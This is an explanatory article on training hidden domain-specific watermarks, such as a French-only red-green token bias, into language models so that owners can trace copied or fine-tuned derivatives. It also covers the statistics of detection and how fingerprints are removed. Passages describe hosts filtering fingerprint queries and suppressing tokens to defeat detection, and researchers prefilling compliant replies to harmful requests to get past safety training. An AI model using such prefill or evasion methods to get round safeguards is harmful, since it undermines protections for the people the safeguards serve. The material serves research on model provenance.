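# Domain-specific watermarks for tracing fine-tuned language models, and how well they resist removal

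## Why a model's origin has to be shown from its answers

A domain-specific watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer trains a language model to put into its answers only on one subject or in one language. The developer can later ask another company's chatbot questions on that subject or in that language, run a statistical test on the replies, and judge whether the model behind the chatbot descends from the marked one. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab et al., 2025) introduced the technique, with French as its main example. The marked models use certain secretly chosen words more often when they answer French questions, and answer in English much as they did before. Developers need this and several other methods of tracing models because companies now release models that anyone can copy, alter and rename.

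### Weights, tokens and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the training process has set. Text goes in and comes out as tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

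$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting open to whoever runs the model. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next.

In a toy vocabulary of three words, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. Adding 1 to the second logit gives the first two words equal probabilities of about 0.47. A reader wouldn't notice this change in a single sentence, but it would show up in word counts over thousands of tokens. The watermarks discussed here use additions of this kind.

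An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer offers for download. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it and change it, most often by fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted replies more probable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Both take far less computation than the original training. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that training Meta's first LLaMA model took 2,048 high-end processors 23 days. They fine-tuned a LLaMA 2 model of 13 billion parameters on a few dozen examples in less than a minute on one such processor.

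The model's owner, the party that trained it, fine-tunes it before release to add the mark, a step researchers call embedding. Someone else may later fine-tune the marked copy for a different reason, such as making it better at mathematics, and may weaken the mark without knowing it exists.

The host is someone other than the model's owner who runs a suspect model behind an interface. In a typical case, the model's licence forbids commercial use, but the host downloads the weights, fine-tunes them, renames the result and sells access through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send questions and receive replies). The owner then has only black-box access, meaning they can ask questions and read the answers as any customer can, but cannot see the weights. The host also chooses the temperature, may filter inputs and outputs, and may place a system prompt (a standing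 instruction that users do not see) before every question. Even with clear evidence of the model's origin, the owner could not be sure of a legal remedy because, as Gloaguen and colleagues note, no precedent yet settles whether such licences are enforceable.

### How origins have come to light

In 2024 a team of three, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released Llama3-V, which drew wide attention for its performance. Users soon noticed that its code closely resembled that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from the Chinese firm ModelBest and Tsinghua University, with some variable names changed. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), the two models also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special symbols that the Chinese team had newly defined. The most telling evidence came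 from Llama3-V's behaviour, since it could read characters from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, texts from China's Warring States period. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua said that his team had scanned and labelled this material by hand and had never published it, and that even the two models' errors matched (Shine, *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*). The students conceded that "our architecture is very similar", apologised, and said they had taken the model down (South China Morning Post, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*).

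Identical mistakes on private data are hard to explain by coincidence. The Tsinghua team was lucky to have such evidence, though, and most model owners could not count on having it.

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted the files of miqu-1-70b, an unusually strong model, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Observers suspected it came from the French company Mistral, partly because the posting gave the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an older model, as VentureBeat reported in *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. (Quantising a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.) Mensch did not say what the watermark was or whether it had helped. The files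 were public, so Mistral could inspect them, but if the customer had quietly run the model behind an API, Mistral would have had only the model's answers as evidence.

A case from March 2026 comes closer to that situation. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer known as Fynn found the model's identifier by routing Cursor's API traffic through a proxy server, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who examined the model. There turned out to be no breach, since Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks.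 In a post reproduced by Dataconomy (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor said that only about a quarter of the total compute went into the base model and the rest into later training, which was why the two models' test results differ so much. Comparing benchmark scores would therefore have given little evidence of the model's origin, and a more careful host would have removed the identifier.

Other accusations are still disputed. In July 2025, an entity called HonestAGI alleged an "extraordinary correlation" between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's laboratory said it had developed and trained its model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025).

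All these disputes are about whether one model was built from another's weights. Distillation instead trains a new model on an existing model's answers, so the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights. OpenAI has accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

### What can count as evidence

Even when a suspect model's weights are available, comparing them with the owner's may not show whether the model was derived from the owner's. Xu and colleagues measured the average distance between the weights of LLaMA 2 7B and those of fourteen other models of similar size and design, eleven of which were derived from it. The three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145, while the derivatives ranged from 0.7 to 189. Because the most heavily retrained derivative was further from LLaMA 2 7B than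 any unrelated model was, Xu and colleagues concluded that distance cannot settle ownership. The sample is small, and a cut-off at 100 would have misclassified only that derivative, but heavily retrained copies are the ones an owner would most need help identifying.

More refined methods include HuRef, which relies on the direction of a model's parameter vector staying stable under fine-tuning, and REEF, which compares the internal activations of two models. In a Korean dispute in January 2026, a chief executive named Ko accused the company Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. The accusation rested on a 96.8% similarity in parts of the LayerNorm parameters, which are small sets of scaling numbers inside the network. Upstage responded the next day by disclosing its full training record at a public session, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI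 Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. In *solar vs glm*, Ko acknowledges that LayerNorm values alone cannot show whether one model derives from another, and recommends HuRef and REEF for further work. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that methods of this kind have so far proved robust, but an owner cannot use them without access to the suspect model's weights.

With black-box access, an owner can look for natural quirks in an unmarked model. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) describe two methods in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* The first uses an automated search to find a string of odd-looking tokens that makes only this model return a chosen reply. The second trains a classifier on the style of many models' answers. Neither method changes the weights, so neither can harm the model. However, a host can detect and refuse the odd strings, and the classifier can only choose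 from a fixed list of models, while new ones keep appearing.

Content watermarks address a different question, whether a given text came from a given model. Usually, the software that draws the tokens uses a secret key to favour some of them, as in the red-green scheme that Gloaguen and colleagues build on. Because this happens outside the weights, a host who has downloaded them can remove the watermark by running ordinary sampling software. A domain-specific watermark avoids this problem because the owner trains the model to produce the bias without special sampling software.

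Authors and publishers can also mark their documents so that they can later show that somebody trained a model on them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with invisible Unicode characters. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, which are placed in alternate stretches of the document. A model that trains on enough such documents tends to produce the reply when it is given the cue. The data owner receives a set of $K$ possible marks, picks one at random to use, and keeps the rest as controls. At the audit, the owner tries all of them on the suspect model and ranks them by how often the reply appears. If the model never saw the documents, the chosen mark has no advantage over the others, so the probability that it ranks first is at most one in $K$.

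In tests on two open-weight models of 7 billion parameters, Li and colleagues detected 96.7% of the marked collections with no false alarms. Their threat model excludes deliberate removal of the mark by the model's developer. A positive result also shows only that a model trained on the marked poems, which doesn't prove that it descends from another model, since two models with no common ancestor may have trained on the same poems.

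### P-values and false positives

Every later result depends on two probabilities. The p-value is the probability that an unmarked model would produce a result at least as strong as the observed one by chance. The false positive rate is the probability that a test declares an unmarked model to be marked. The owner controls the false positive rate by fixing a limit in advance and announcing a match only when the p-value falls below it. Gloaguen and colleagues set the limit at 0.001, so an owner who tested a thousand unrelated services should expect about one false alarm.

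The probability that a suspect model is a copy depends partly on how likely copying was before the test, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean that this probability is 99.9%. The p-value's accuracy also depends on assumptions about how unmarked models behave, and these assumptions differ considerably between the schemes below.

### Fingerprints made of secret questions

Before domain-specific watermarks, most black-box methods that alter the model relied on query-key fingerprints. The owner trains the model to give fixed, unusual answers (the keys) to a set of secret questions (the queries), and later asks a suspect model those questions. Some papers use "key" for the question instead.

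*Instructional Fingerprinting* (Xu and colleagues) uses queries that no ordinary user would type, made of jumbled classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random vocabulary tokens. The version for chat models adds a request to decrypt the message and a hint that it is a fingerprint. The answer is always the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The original work used ten such pairs and mixed in five ordinary instruction examples for each, to keep the model from producing nonsense on other inputs. Gloaguen and colleagues used the method as a baseline, with eight queries, and counted a single exact match among the replies as a detection. The protection against false positives is informal and relies on an unmarked model being unlikely to give that answer.

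In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use natural questions, and a much larger number of them. They reason that an owner needs many questions because other hosts can block each one once the owner has revealed it in a dispute. Natural questions with random answers damage the model after a few hundred pairs, so they choose answers that are sensible but unlikely. They rank the possible next tokens by probability, set aside the most probable ones that together make up 80%, and pick at random one of the next three. The original model gave these answers an average probability of 0.014. They fitted 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in benchmark scores.

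The random pick also gives a bound on false positives. Whatever an unrelated model says, it cannot guess which of the $k$ candidates the owner picked more than one time in $k$ on average. For $M$ questions and a threshold of $m$ matches, the false positive rate is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right).$$

Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,024 questions with $k=3$. At a false positive rate of 0.001, the formula requires 401 matches, or about 39% of the questions.

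The third scheme, Chain & Hash, derives its answers cryptographically. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) write ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question, they feed that question and the full lists of questions and answers into a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number that nobody can control. The last byte of the number selects the answer. Changing one question changes the selection for all ten, so nobody can pick convenient answers one at a time. This is meant to guard against false claims of ownership.

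In Chain & Hash, two correct answers out of ten are enough to show a model's origin. Chain & Hash reports a match rate below one in a thousand per question on unmarked models, and uses the rate of one in a thousand to calculate a false positive rate of about 0.00004. If we assume only that the hash spreads its choices evenly over 256 answers, the same calculation gives roughly 0.0007, which is higher but rests on fewer assumptions. Gloaguen and colleagues did not include Chain & Hash in their comparison.

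### Why memorised answers are fragile

Some fingerprints can be verified only if the model gives an exact answer, so an instruction that changes how it answers can break them. Gloaguen and colleagues tested a system prompt that told the model to advertise the name of a fictitious company before answering, and ran each verification five times. *Instructional Fingerprinting* failed in all five runs on the smallest of their three models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and in four of five on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, but succeeded in all five on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. *Scalable Fingerprinting* failed every time on the two larger models. The instruction had nothing to do with fingerprints, and many companies would write a similar one. Russinovich and colleagues foresaw the problem and trained their model on the secret questions under many different system prompts, so this weakness can be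 fixed, though the fix requires more elaborate embedding.

Fine-tuning damages a fingerprint less visibly. The owner has raised the probability of one answer to one question, and further training on other material can lower it until an ordinary answer becomes more likely. The model then returns the ordinary answer and the test records a miss, although the fingerprinted answer may still be far more probable than it was before embedding. Longer answers are easier to lose because every token must survive. If each of ten tokens independently survives with probability 0.9, the whole answer survives with probability of about 0.35.

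This may explain part of a sharp disagreement in the published results. *Scalable Fingerprinting* embedded 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and replies, and found 77% of the answers intact, nearly twice the 401-match threshold. (Without the safeguards that keep the model close to its original weights, the figure was 97%, but benchmark performance was lower.) Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data and could not detect the fingerprint in any run on their three models. *Scalable Fingerprinting* used a base model, one not yet trained to hold a conversation, and checked a single token. Gloaguen and colleagues used chat models and counted exact matches with trained replies that could run to several sentences. They describe their changes to the method as minimal, but a longer exact match is harder to preserve, which probably contributed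 to the failure.

A host can also detect garbled queries. When Gloaguen and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to pick out suspicious traffic, it flagged both the queries and the answers of *Instructional Fingerprinting*, but not the natural questions of *Scalable Fingerprinting*. Natural wording helps against such filters, but the fingerprint still depends on an exact answer. Nasery, Contente and colleagues showed that a hostile host can exploit this too, by suppressing the model's most probable opening tokens.

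Gloaguen and colleagues instead measure a small excess of favoured tokens across the whole reply, rather than checking for an exact answer. If the domain is French, any French question can serve as a query, so rewording the question or adding a system prompt usually keeps the input within the domain. If fine-tuning removes half of the excess, the owner can still detect the remaining half by asking more questions.

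## How a watermark is trained into one domain

The owner wants an excess of favoured tokens in French answers and none in English ones, although the same weights produce both. To state this exactly, let $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})$ stand for the probabilities that the original model gives to the next token after the text $x_{<t}$, and $p_\theta$ for those of the marked model. Let $W_\xi$ be a rule that shifts the probabilities in a pattern that depends on a secret key $\xi$. A domain-specific watermark is a change to the weights after which

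$$p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) \approx \begin{cases} W_\xi\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big) & \text{inside the domain,}\\[4pt] p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{everywhere else.}\end{cases}$$

The domain is the type of prompt for which the owner wants the watermark to appear, such as questions in French, mathematics exercises or medical articles to complete. Both lines are approximate because training only brings the model close to these targets.

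### The red-green scheme

For the rule $W_\xi$, Gloaguen and colleagues chose the red-green scheme, which Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Its designers had in mind a company that runs its own model and later wants to recognise the model's text. For every token, the company's software goes through five steps:

1. It runs the model on the text so far and obtains a logit for each token in the vocabulary.
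2. It feeds the last $k$ tokens (the context) and the secret key into a pseudorandom function. The output looks random but is always the same for the same key and context.
3. It uses that output to shuffle the vocabulary, and puts a share $\gamma$ of the tokens on a green list and the rest on a red list.
4. It adds a constant $\delta$, the strength of the watermark, to the logit of every green token.
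5. It converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax and draws the next token.

With $k=1$, the green and red lists depend only on the previous token. The word *blanche* might be green after *maison* and red after *robe*, so no word becomes conspicuously common overall. With $k=0$, the same two lists apply at every position.

Anyone who has the key can rebuild each list from the text and count the green tokens without running the model. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues with $\gamma=0.25$ and $\delta=2$, a marked passage of 36 tokens contained 28 green ones. A human writer would have used about 9, and the probability of reaching 28 by chance is about $6\times10^{-14}$.

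A simpler version of the scheme forbids red tokens. This fails on fixed phrases. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the model could not write the name whenever "Obama" is on the red list. Adding a constant instead lets the model use a red token when nothing else fits.

### The signal needs a choice of words

Adding $\delta$ to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by $e^\delta$. If the green tokens together had probability $g$ before the change, then at a temperature of 1 the chance of drawing a green token becomes

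$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{g\,e^{\delta} + 1 - g}.$$

Gloaguen and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 4$, and $e^4$ is about 54.6. If every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, the green tokens start with a quarter of the probability, and

$$g' = \frac{0.25 \times 54.6}{0.25\times 54.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.95.$$

The chance of a green token rises from 25% to about 95%. Now suppose that one red token has probability 0.999 and that the remaining 0.001 lies entirely on green tokens. Then

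$$g' = \frac{0.001\times 54.6}{0.001\times 54.6 + 0.999} \approx 0.05,$$

so the chance rises from 0.1% to only about 5%, and the model still picks the red token about 19 times in 20. The two cases differ in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The watermark needs entropy because it works by tipping the choice between words, and at many points in a text there is hardly any choice to tip.

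In practice the single likely token is sometimes green and sometimes red, depending on the key. Averaged over all keys, an unmarked text has 25% green tokens when $\gamma=0.25$. The formula gives these averages for marked text:

| Probabilities of the next token | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.999, the rest spread thinly | 25.0% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Two tokens at 0.5 each | 33.7% | 39.3% | 43.1% |
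| All tokens equally likely | 47.5% | 71.1% | 94.8% |

When the model is choosing between two words, raising the strength from 2 to 4 adds less than four percentage points to the share of green words. The bias has no effect when both words are green or both are red, so the share cannot exceed 43.75% at any strength. In real text, the model also gives small probabilities to less suitable words, and much of the additional strength goes into making those more likely.

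Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. They measure the spread of a distribution by its spike entropy,

$$S(p,z)=\sum_i \frac{p_i}{1+z\,p_i}, \qquad z=\frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta-1)}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma},$$

which is lowest when a single token has all the probability. If a text of $T$ tokens has an average spike entropy of at least $S^\star$, the expected number of green tokens is at least

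$$\frac{\gamma\, e^\delta}{1+(e^\delta-1)\gamma}\;S^\star\, T.$$

With $\gamma=0.25$ and $\delta=4$, the bound is about $0.948\,S^\star T$. An even spread over a large vocabulary has a spike entropy close to 1, which gives the 95% in the worked example. When the next token is certain, the spike entropy is about 0.264 and the bound falls to 25%, the same as chance. In a test on news text with OPT-1.3B, an early open-weight model, at $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=2$, the bound was 142 green tokens out of 200. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5, compared with about 100 expected in unmarked text.

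Most of the marked texts that escaped detection in that test were passages where the model had few likely words to choose from. One was a sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format. Another continued a newspaper article with a player's remarks, which the model had apparently memorized, and the marked and unmarked models produced the same words.

An owner therefore has to choose a domain with enough entropy. Gloaguen and colleagues measured how often they could detect the mark in a single 200-token answer, using a threshold that 1% of unmarked texts would pass. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 89% in French, 79% in health and 12% in mathematics. The low rate in mathematics seems to come mainly from the subject itself rather than from confining the mark to one domain, since a copy marked in all three domains at once still reached only 20% there. The unmarked Qwen's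 answers had a perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, of 2.2 in mathematics and 4.4 in French. A 1-billion-parameter Llama did better, with 98% in French, 85% in health and 70% in mathematics.

### From the sampling software into the weights

The red-green scheme works in the sampling software, so a host who has the weights can drop the watermark, even by accident. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that the software a user installs may not support the watermark. They proposed watermark distillation, which trains a model to produce on its own the probabilities that a watermarking sampler would have produced.

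The method uses two copies of the same model, a frozen teacher and a student whose weights are trained. Both process the same text. At each position, the training program computes the green list from the key and the preceding tokens, adds $\delta$ to the teacher's logits for the green tokens, and converts the result to probabilities. It then adjusts the student's weights to move the student's probabilities towards these. After training on enough text, the student favours the green tokens without having the key or any list.

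The training text doesn't need to be watermarked, because it only supplies contexts and the training program ignores which token the human author wrote next. This makes data easy to find, since any large collection of ordinary French text can be used to train a French watermark.

Gu and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require access to the teacher's logits. They generated 640,000 watermarked passages with the teacher and fine-tuned the student on them in the usual way. This works even when the two models have different vocabularies, but it takes longer because the teacher must first generate all the text token by token. Gloaguen and colleagues use the logit-based method.

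A student learns some settings of the red-green scheme much more easily than others. With $\gamma=0.25$ and $\delta=2$, Gu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, and tested 200-token passages generated by the trained model. The median p-value was $2\times10^{-17}$ for $k=0$ and $7\times10^{-9}$ for $k=1$, but 0.1 for $k=2$, where an unmarked model would give 0.5. Applying the watermark directly in the sampler gave values below $10^{-15}$ in all three settings, so the difference comes from learning. Five times as much training lowered the median for $k=2$ to 0.012.

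The number of lists probably explains most of this. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such as Llama 2's, there are 32,000 green lists at $k=1$ and about a billion at $k=2$. Most pairs of tokens never appear in the training text, and a student can't infer their lists from those of other pairs because the lists are unrelated.

Gloaguen and colleagues found the same pattern in French with a 1-billion-parameter Llama. At $\delta=4$, they detected the mark in 98% of single answers with $k=1$, 42% with $k=2$ and 3% with $k=3$. Reducing $\delta$ to 2 lowered the rate for $k=1$ to 63%. They chose $k=1$, although Kirchenbauer and colleagues had recommended 2 or 3 for a sampler to keep the lists secret. With $k=1$, an observer who collects enough marked text can count which words follow which and work out part of the lists.

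A watermark in the weights also works at whatever temperature the host chooses. In tests by Gu and colleagues with $k=1$ and $\delta=2$, the median p-value fell from $7\times10^{-9}$ at a temperature of 1 to about $10^{-12}$ when the model always chose the most probable token. Lowering the temperature divides all the logits by a smaller number, which enlarges the learned bias.

Gu and colleagues tried to watermark everything a model writes and found that further training on ordinary text removed the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues argue that confining the watermark to one domain makes it harder to remove and leaves the rest of the model's output unaffected. Fine-tuning on English code, for example, gives the model few examples that counteract a watermark it produces only in French.

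### The two training losses

Like Gu and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues start with a frozen teacher $\theta_0$ and a student $\theta$ that is initially identical to it. At every step, they take one batch of text from the domain and another from a general collection that should contain nothing from the domain. For each batch, they compute a separate loss, which measures how far the student is from its target. They then adjust the student's weights to reduce the first loss plus $\lambda$ times the second, where $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts.

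On text from the domain, the loss is that of watermark distillation:

$$L_{\text{mark}}(\theta)(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(W_\xi\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as $Q$ departs from $P$. If two French words are equally likely at some point and only one is green, then with $\delta=4$ the target probability of the green word is 0.982. The student starts at 0.5, where its loss is about 0.60, and the loss drops to about 0.05 if it reaches 0.9.

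On the general text, the student should stay as it was. The loss there adds up only the probability that the student gives a token beyond what the teacher gives it. Written out over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$, it is

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\;\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\max\big(p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})-p_{\theta_0}(v\mid x_{<t}),\,0\big).$$

Gloaguen and colleagues made the loss one-sided because of how the red-green scheme distorts text. The scheme raises the probability of green tokens, including many that were unlikely under the original model. A trace of the watermark in English would therefore show up as added probability on such tokens, and the loss penalizes that increase.

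The loss also penalizes the student for giving some tokens less probability than the teacher does, because each set of probabilities adds up to 1, and whatever the student takes from some tokens it must add to others. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the student has removed 0.07 from the first word and added 0.06 and 0.01 to the other two, so the one-sided sum is 0.07 whether it counts the decreases or the increases. The loss is therefore zero only when the student matches the teacher on every token, and at each position it equals the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

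The form of this loss matters most for small errors. If the student differs from the teacher by a small amount $\varepsilon$ on a token, the one-sided loss grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the KL divergence would grow with $\varepsilon^2$. Training therefore keeps pushing the student toward the teacher's probabilities even when it is already close to them, which suits the goal of leaving English unchanged. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained models without this loss, the owner could still detect the mark and it stayed within its domain, but the models did slightly worse on benchmarks.

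### Settings and cost

For the French mark, the domain text comes from Lucie, an open corpus for training language models, and the general text comes from OpenWebText and Alpaca-GPT4. Gloaguen and colleagues train for 2,500 steps, with 64 sequences of 512 tokens in each batch. This totals 81.92 million tokens, half as many as Gu and colleagues used in their main runs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rises to $2\times10^{-5}$ over the first 250 steps and then declines.

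Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that training in the watermark costs about $6 at a commercial cloud provider's prices. *Instructional Fingerprinting* needed about 0.71 million tokens and *Scalable Fingerprinting* about 7.19 million, and each cost less than a dollar. Training and evaluating one marked model took around four hours on a single high-end processor. Larger models need more computation per token, so marking a very large one would cost more, but the amount would still be negligible compared with the cost of the original training.

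The student learns the watermark from a French corpus, but the owner later looks for it in a different kind of text, the suspect model's replies to French instructions. The watermark still appears there, which suggests that the model has tied it to the language and not to a particular type of document.

### Which green tokens to favour

The watermarking teacher that Gloaguen and colleagues use adds the same amount, $\delta$, to the logit of every green token. At $\delta=4$, a green token that was 54.6 times less likely than the top red token becomes equally likely. In one of their sample answers, the watermarked 1-billion-parameter Llama explains in French how to repair a tap and recommends "un little tube PVC", using "little" instead of *petit*. A bias toward unlikely tokens could well cause such a slip, though a model of that size also makes mistakes without a watermark.

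In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the fact that Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the scheme to watermark content. A content watermark has to be detectable in a single text, which may be short or edited, so it needs a strong signal at almost every position. An owner testing a model can combine the answers to a thousand questions, so a signal at far fewer positions is enough.

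Their alternative, the near-tie teacher, raises only those green tokens that the original model already considered nearly as good as its first choice. If $\ell_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, $\ell_t^{\max}$ the highest logit there and $G_t$ the green list, the favoured set is

$$S_t=\{v\in G_t : \ell_t^{\max}-\ell_t(v)<\tau\}.$$

The gap between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so $\tau$ sets how much less likely a token can be than the most likely one and still receive the bias. To choose $\tau$, Hwang and colleagues measure the gap between the best and second-best tokens throughout the training text and take a percentile of these gaps. If they use the 30th percentile, the second-best token is within $\tau$ of the best at 30% of positions, and the watermark can change the choice of token only at those positions. The rest of the training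 stays the same.

Hwang and colleagues also prove that the choice of green tokens affects how surprising the text is, even when the strength of the signal doesn't change. If two sets of green tokens have the same total probability and receive the same bias, they yield the same expected share of green tokens and the same KL divergence from the original distribution. But the text is less surprising if the set consists of a few likely tokens rather than many unlikely ones. The bias multiplies the weight of every token in the set by the same factor, so the added probability is divided among them in their original proportions, and whether it goes to good or poor tokens depends on what the set contains.

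In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, percentiles between 30 and 50 gave the best balance between detection and quality. At the 30th percentile, 256 tokens were too few to detect the mark, but the signal passed the threshold with more text. The owner must also run the original model over every answer the suspect model returns to find the positions that count, whereas the ordinary red-green test needs only the key.

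### What can serve as a domain

French is a convenient domain because the model can recognise it from a few words, it offers many word choices, and a mostly English collection of general text contains little French. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried much less natural domains, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama with $k=1$ and $\delta=4$.

In one experiment, researchers used the presence of a single token as the domain. They added a new special token to the vocabulary and placed it at the start of every training text that was to carry the mark. The general text came from the same collection, OpenWebText, without the token. They then had the model continue a thousand news articles for 200 tokens each, with and without the special token. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected the mark in more than 95% of the continuations with the token and in almost none of those without. The subject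 and style were the same in both cases, so a domain need not be a topic or a language, and any feature of the input that the model can reliably recognise may be enough.

A token trigger would keep the watermark out of ordinary users' responses, since they would never type the token. But it would lose much of the advantage over secret questions, because a host could find the unfamiliar entry in the vocabulary and delete it from every incoming message. Filtering out French would be much harder.

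The model also learned to switch the mark on and off within a text. Gloaguen and colleagues placed an opening and a closing token around stretches of 200 to 400 tokens, and applied the watermark loss between them and the general loss outside. After an opening token, the model wrote marked text. It wrote normally after a closed stretch of unmarked text, but when the closed stretch was marked, a slight trace of the mark continued past the closing token. The model seems to have picked up the pattern from the preceding text. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such tokens to mark only the reasoning, or only the answer, of a model that thinks before it answers.

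They had less success with several keys in one model. They introduced four trigger tokens, gave each its own key, and doubled the batch to 128 sequences so that every batch contained enough examples of each. Detection fell to about 50% on average at a false positive rate of 1%. Each key colours the vocabulary independently, so text that carries one mark should look unmarked under the other three keys. In some cases, testing with the wrong key detected a mark far more often than it should have, which means the model was partly mixing the marks. An owner who gave each customer or subject area its own key could therefore confuse them. The experiment used the smallest of their models, and a larger one might keep the keys apart better.

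The result also depends on how cleanly the owner separates the two training collections. With the single-token trigger, Gloaguen and colleagues deliberately put some texts with the token into the general collection, where the loss teaches the model not to mark them. Adding up to 5% of such texts made no significant difference. From 10% onwards, the mark appeared increasingly often in text without the token, and at 50% the model behaved much the same with and without it. Health texts are harder to filter out than texts with a special token, because a general collection of web pages will contain medical advice under many headings, and the owner must find and remove most of it.

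The last of these domains was harmful content. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the watermark on a set of harmful texts. To test the watermark despite the model's safety training, they wrote the first words of a compliant reply to each of 300 harmful requests and let the model continue. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected the watermark in 50% of the continuations, compared with less than 1% of answers to general questions.

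They suggest that a developer could use such a mark to trace harmful text that its model has produced. A 50% detection rate is modest for that purpose because it would miss half of all such texts at this length, and a threshold that flags one innocent text in a hundred is too loose for accusing anyone. The same rate would be enough to identify a model, because the owner can combine many answers. In practice, though, the owner would have to send a stranger's service hundreds of harmful requests and break through its safeguards to get the answers, whereas a few hundred ordinary questions in French would be enough.

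## How the owner tests a suspect model

To test a suspect chatbot, the owner needs only a customer account, the secret key and the marked model's tokenizer. The test has six steps:

1. Before seeing any answers, choose the false positive rate and a fixed set of ordinary questions from the domain.
2. Send the questions and save the replies.
3. Split the replies into tokens and join them into one long sequence.
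4. List every pair made up of a context (with $k=1$, the previous token) and the token that follows it, and delete any pair that has already appeared.
5. Rebuild the green list for each context from the key, and count the remaining pairs whose second token is green.
6. Turn the count into a score, $Z$, and declare a match if the score is above the threshold for the chosen false positive rate.

The owner should fix the number of questions in advance, because checking the score after every answer and stopping as soon as it passes creates many chances for a false alarm. Joining the answers into one test avoids a similar problem. It keeps the overall false positive rate at the chosen level, while testing each answer separately would add another chance of a false alarm each time.

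### From a count to a score

If a text has nothing to do with the key, each distinct pair is green with probability $\gamma$, the green share of the vocabulary. Among $n$ distinct pairs, the owner therefore expects $n\gamma$ green ones by chance. If they find $g$, the score is

$$Z=\frac{g-n\gamma}{\beta\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

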